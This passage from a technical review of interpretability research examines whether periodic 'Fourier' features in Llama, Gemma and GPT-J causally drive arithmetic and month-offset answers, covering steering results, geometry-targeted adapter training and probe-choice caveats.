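| Success of direct steering with Fourier features | 52% | about 5%, near chance |

Gemma's activations have visible periodic structure. Around layer 35, they begin to form a circle ordered by the last digit of the answer, and the circle is clear by layer 38. Juan and colleagues conclude that such geometry reflects the representation but is not its causal basis.

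The 84 percent figure for Llama is the effect of swapping the 11 directions nearest to the Fourier planes, not the planes themselves. On average, only 13 percent of these directions' squared length lies inside the planes. Eleven directions are also a larger share of a full set of 16 than of a full set of 22. Swapping 11 directions chosen at random from each full set would show how much of the gap between the models comes from this difference in share.

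Gemma's 23 percent is also hard to interpret because the effects of the two halves of its directions aren't additive. The halves recover 23 and 7 percent separately but 100 percent together. This may be due to the scoring, since Gemma generates numbers one digit at a time and a swap counts as successful only if the whole answer is right. If half of the directions set the first digit and the other half set the second, neither half alone would often get the whole answer right, although both would be essential.

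Other results from Juan and colleagues show that a set of directions can score very low and still hold half of the answer. They split the 22 directions into nine that align with the output weights for digits and 13 that those weights cannot read. Editing the nine made Gemma write the new first digit with 95 percent probability. Editing the 13 produced the complete new answer in only 3 to 6 percent of cases. But when they gave the 13 the values for 57 and the nine the values for 52, the second digit was usually 7, matching the 13. In a closer test of such pairs, the second digit changed to match the 13 in 77.6 percent of cases.

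Direct steering in Gemma stayed near chance at every layer and position tested, so scoring is less likely to explain its failure. Information can be decoded from Gemma's Fourier planes, but present evidence suggests that they can't be used to steer the model.

### Training the geometry

Todd and colleagues turned the question round and asked whether improving the geometry would improve the answers. They returned to the month questions with Llama 3.1 8B but allowed totals up to 96, where the model was right only 36.3 percent of the time. They trained an adapter, a small addition to the weights of layer 4, without ever rewarding a correct answer. The training signal came from layer 18, in eight planes that represent the starting month and the offset at periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. The adapter had to move the average activation for each value $v$ towards its ideal place on a circle,

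$$\big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi v}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi v}{T}\big),$$

suitably rotated and enlarged, while keeping some spread around that average. All the training questions had totals of 24 or less.

| Training target | Accuracy on totals up to 96 |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.3% |
| Correct answers | 71.9% |
| Ideal circles at four periods | 73.3% |
| Odd and even values only (period 2) | 63.0% |
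| The model's own positions, moved further apart | 61.9% |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 60.5% |
| Ideal circles in random planes | 28.4% |
| Ideal circles with the values shuffled | 10.2% |

The first two trained adapters in the table are the best of their kind. When Todd and colleagues instead chose the settings by accuracy on totals from 25 to 36, geometric and ordinary training both reached 62.8 percent. Geometric training therefore does not clearly beat ordinary training.

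The random planes and the shuffled values show that the location and order of the targets matter. Perfect circles matter less, since points on a line, or the model's own uneven positions spread further apart, gave about two thirds of the improvement. Training on period 2, which only distinguishes odd inputs from even ones, must have improved other parts of the representation as well, because that distinction can't pick out one month from 12.

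The researchers confirmed this by copying the trained model's coordinates in the eight planes into the original model for every prompt. Accuracy rose only from 36.3 to 37.3 percent, about the same as after copying coordinates along random directions. When they instead copied coordinates along the 16 directions in which the two models differed most, accuracy rose to 68.9 percent.

Those 16 directions mainly carry the total. Replacing their values with the average over all prompts with the same total gave 60.5 percent accuracy. Using averages over prompts with the same offset or the same starting month instead gave 22.2 and 20.7 percent, respectively, both lower than with no edit. Training cleaner inputs had produced a cleaner representation of the total, but outside the eight planes.

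The 37.3 percent figure does not prove that Llama ignores its Fourier features. The transplanted planes represent the two inputs, and Feucht and colleagues found that swapping the starting month largely stops working after the layer 18 perceptron. If the transplant took place after that perceptron, the model had already used the inputs. Copying the planes for the total would be a fairer test, particularly as those planes also became more regular during training.

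The line-breaking experiment does not have this problem with inputs, and its result is similar. Todd and colleagues trained an adapter to turn Llama's curve of character counts into an ideal helix at layer 5. They trained another adapter on the correct text.

| Model | Average error in characters | Variance explained by an ideal helix |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 69% |
| Trained on the helix | 7.3 | 93% |
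| Trained on the text | 4.6 | 73% |

Both adapters helped most when the model had seen only a few lines, and with five or more example lines they differed by only about 0.4 characters. The more accurate model has the less regular helix, so regularity can't be the main limit on performance. Copying the helix coordinates from either trained model into the original reduced the error only to 12.9, which fits the earlier finding that deleting the fitted helix does little harm.

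### Layer, model and probe

The table lists the strongest claim that the evidence supports for each feature.

| Feature | Where | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|
| Number helix in GPT-J | The number's token | Dominant for addition |
| Circle of months in Llama | The month's token | Readable |
| Waves in the total in Llama, month questions | Last token, layer 18 | Steerable at ten times normal strength |
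| 28 periodic neurons in Llama | Last token, layer 18 | Necessary, and dominant within one perceptron |
| Fourier-aligned directions in Llama, arithmetic | Last token | Dominant, though mostly outside the Fourier planes |
| Fourier-aligned directions in Gemma | Last token, layer 43 of 48 | Readable |
| Planes for month and offset in Llama | Last token, layer 18 | Readable |
| Fitted helix of character counts in Llama | Layer 5 | Readable |

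Differences between models can't fully explain the range, because results for Llama 3.1 8B alone span most of it. They probably explain part of the contrast with Gemma, which splits numbers into digits, while Llama has a single token for every number up to 999. Gemma also differs in size and training, and it accepts images. Scoring only the first digit of Gemma's answers, or using problems with one-digit answers, could isolate the effect of tokenization.

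The layer matters too, because an edit to the right feature will fail if the model has already used that feature. At a number's own token, the activation mainly has to encode which number it is, and a helix can do that with few parameters. At the last token, the activation has to hold, over successive layers, the two inputs, then their total, and finally scores for the next token. Juan and colleagues worked five layers from the end of Gemma, where the output format already shapes the directions that control the answer, although they also tried steering at other layers.

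The choice of probe may matter most. Suppose two units encode whether a total is even or odd as 1 or −1, the first exactly and the second with some noise, and later layers read only the second. A probe trained to predict parity puts all its weight on the first unit because that unit is exact. The probe then predicts parity perfectly, but steering along its direction has no effect because later layers don't read that unit.

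Kantamneni and Tegmark avoided this problem by fitting in the opposite direction, predicting the activation from the number. In this example, that would find the wave in both units. They also replaced the whole vector with the fitted one, so nothing of the old number remained to interfere with the new one. The steering experiments on months instead used probes that predict waves from activations, and left everything outside the probed planes unchanged. Both differences would make the periodic features look weaker in the month experiments.

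Distributed alignment search looks for directions that change the answer, so it doesn't favour clean but unused copies. However, a flexible search can find directions that control the output even though the model doesn't normally use them. Todd and colleagues cite earlier work on such illusory effects. This objection applies less to the swaps between addition and months, because the researchers trained the directions on each task separately and then predicted what would happen when they moved a total from one task to the other.

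One could test these explanations on the month questions by fitting layer 18's activations from the total, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did for GPT-J, and steering along the fitted directions. If the probe caused most of the trouble, steering should work at close to its normal strength. If steering still has to be ten times stronger than normal, Llama must represent much of the total in a form that these waves don't describe.
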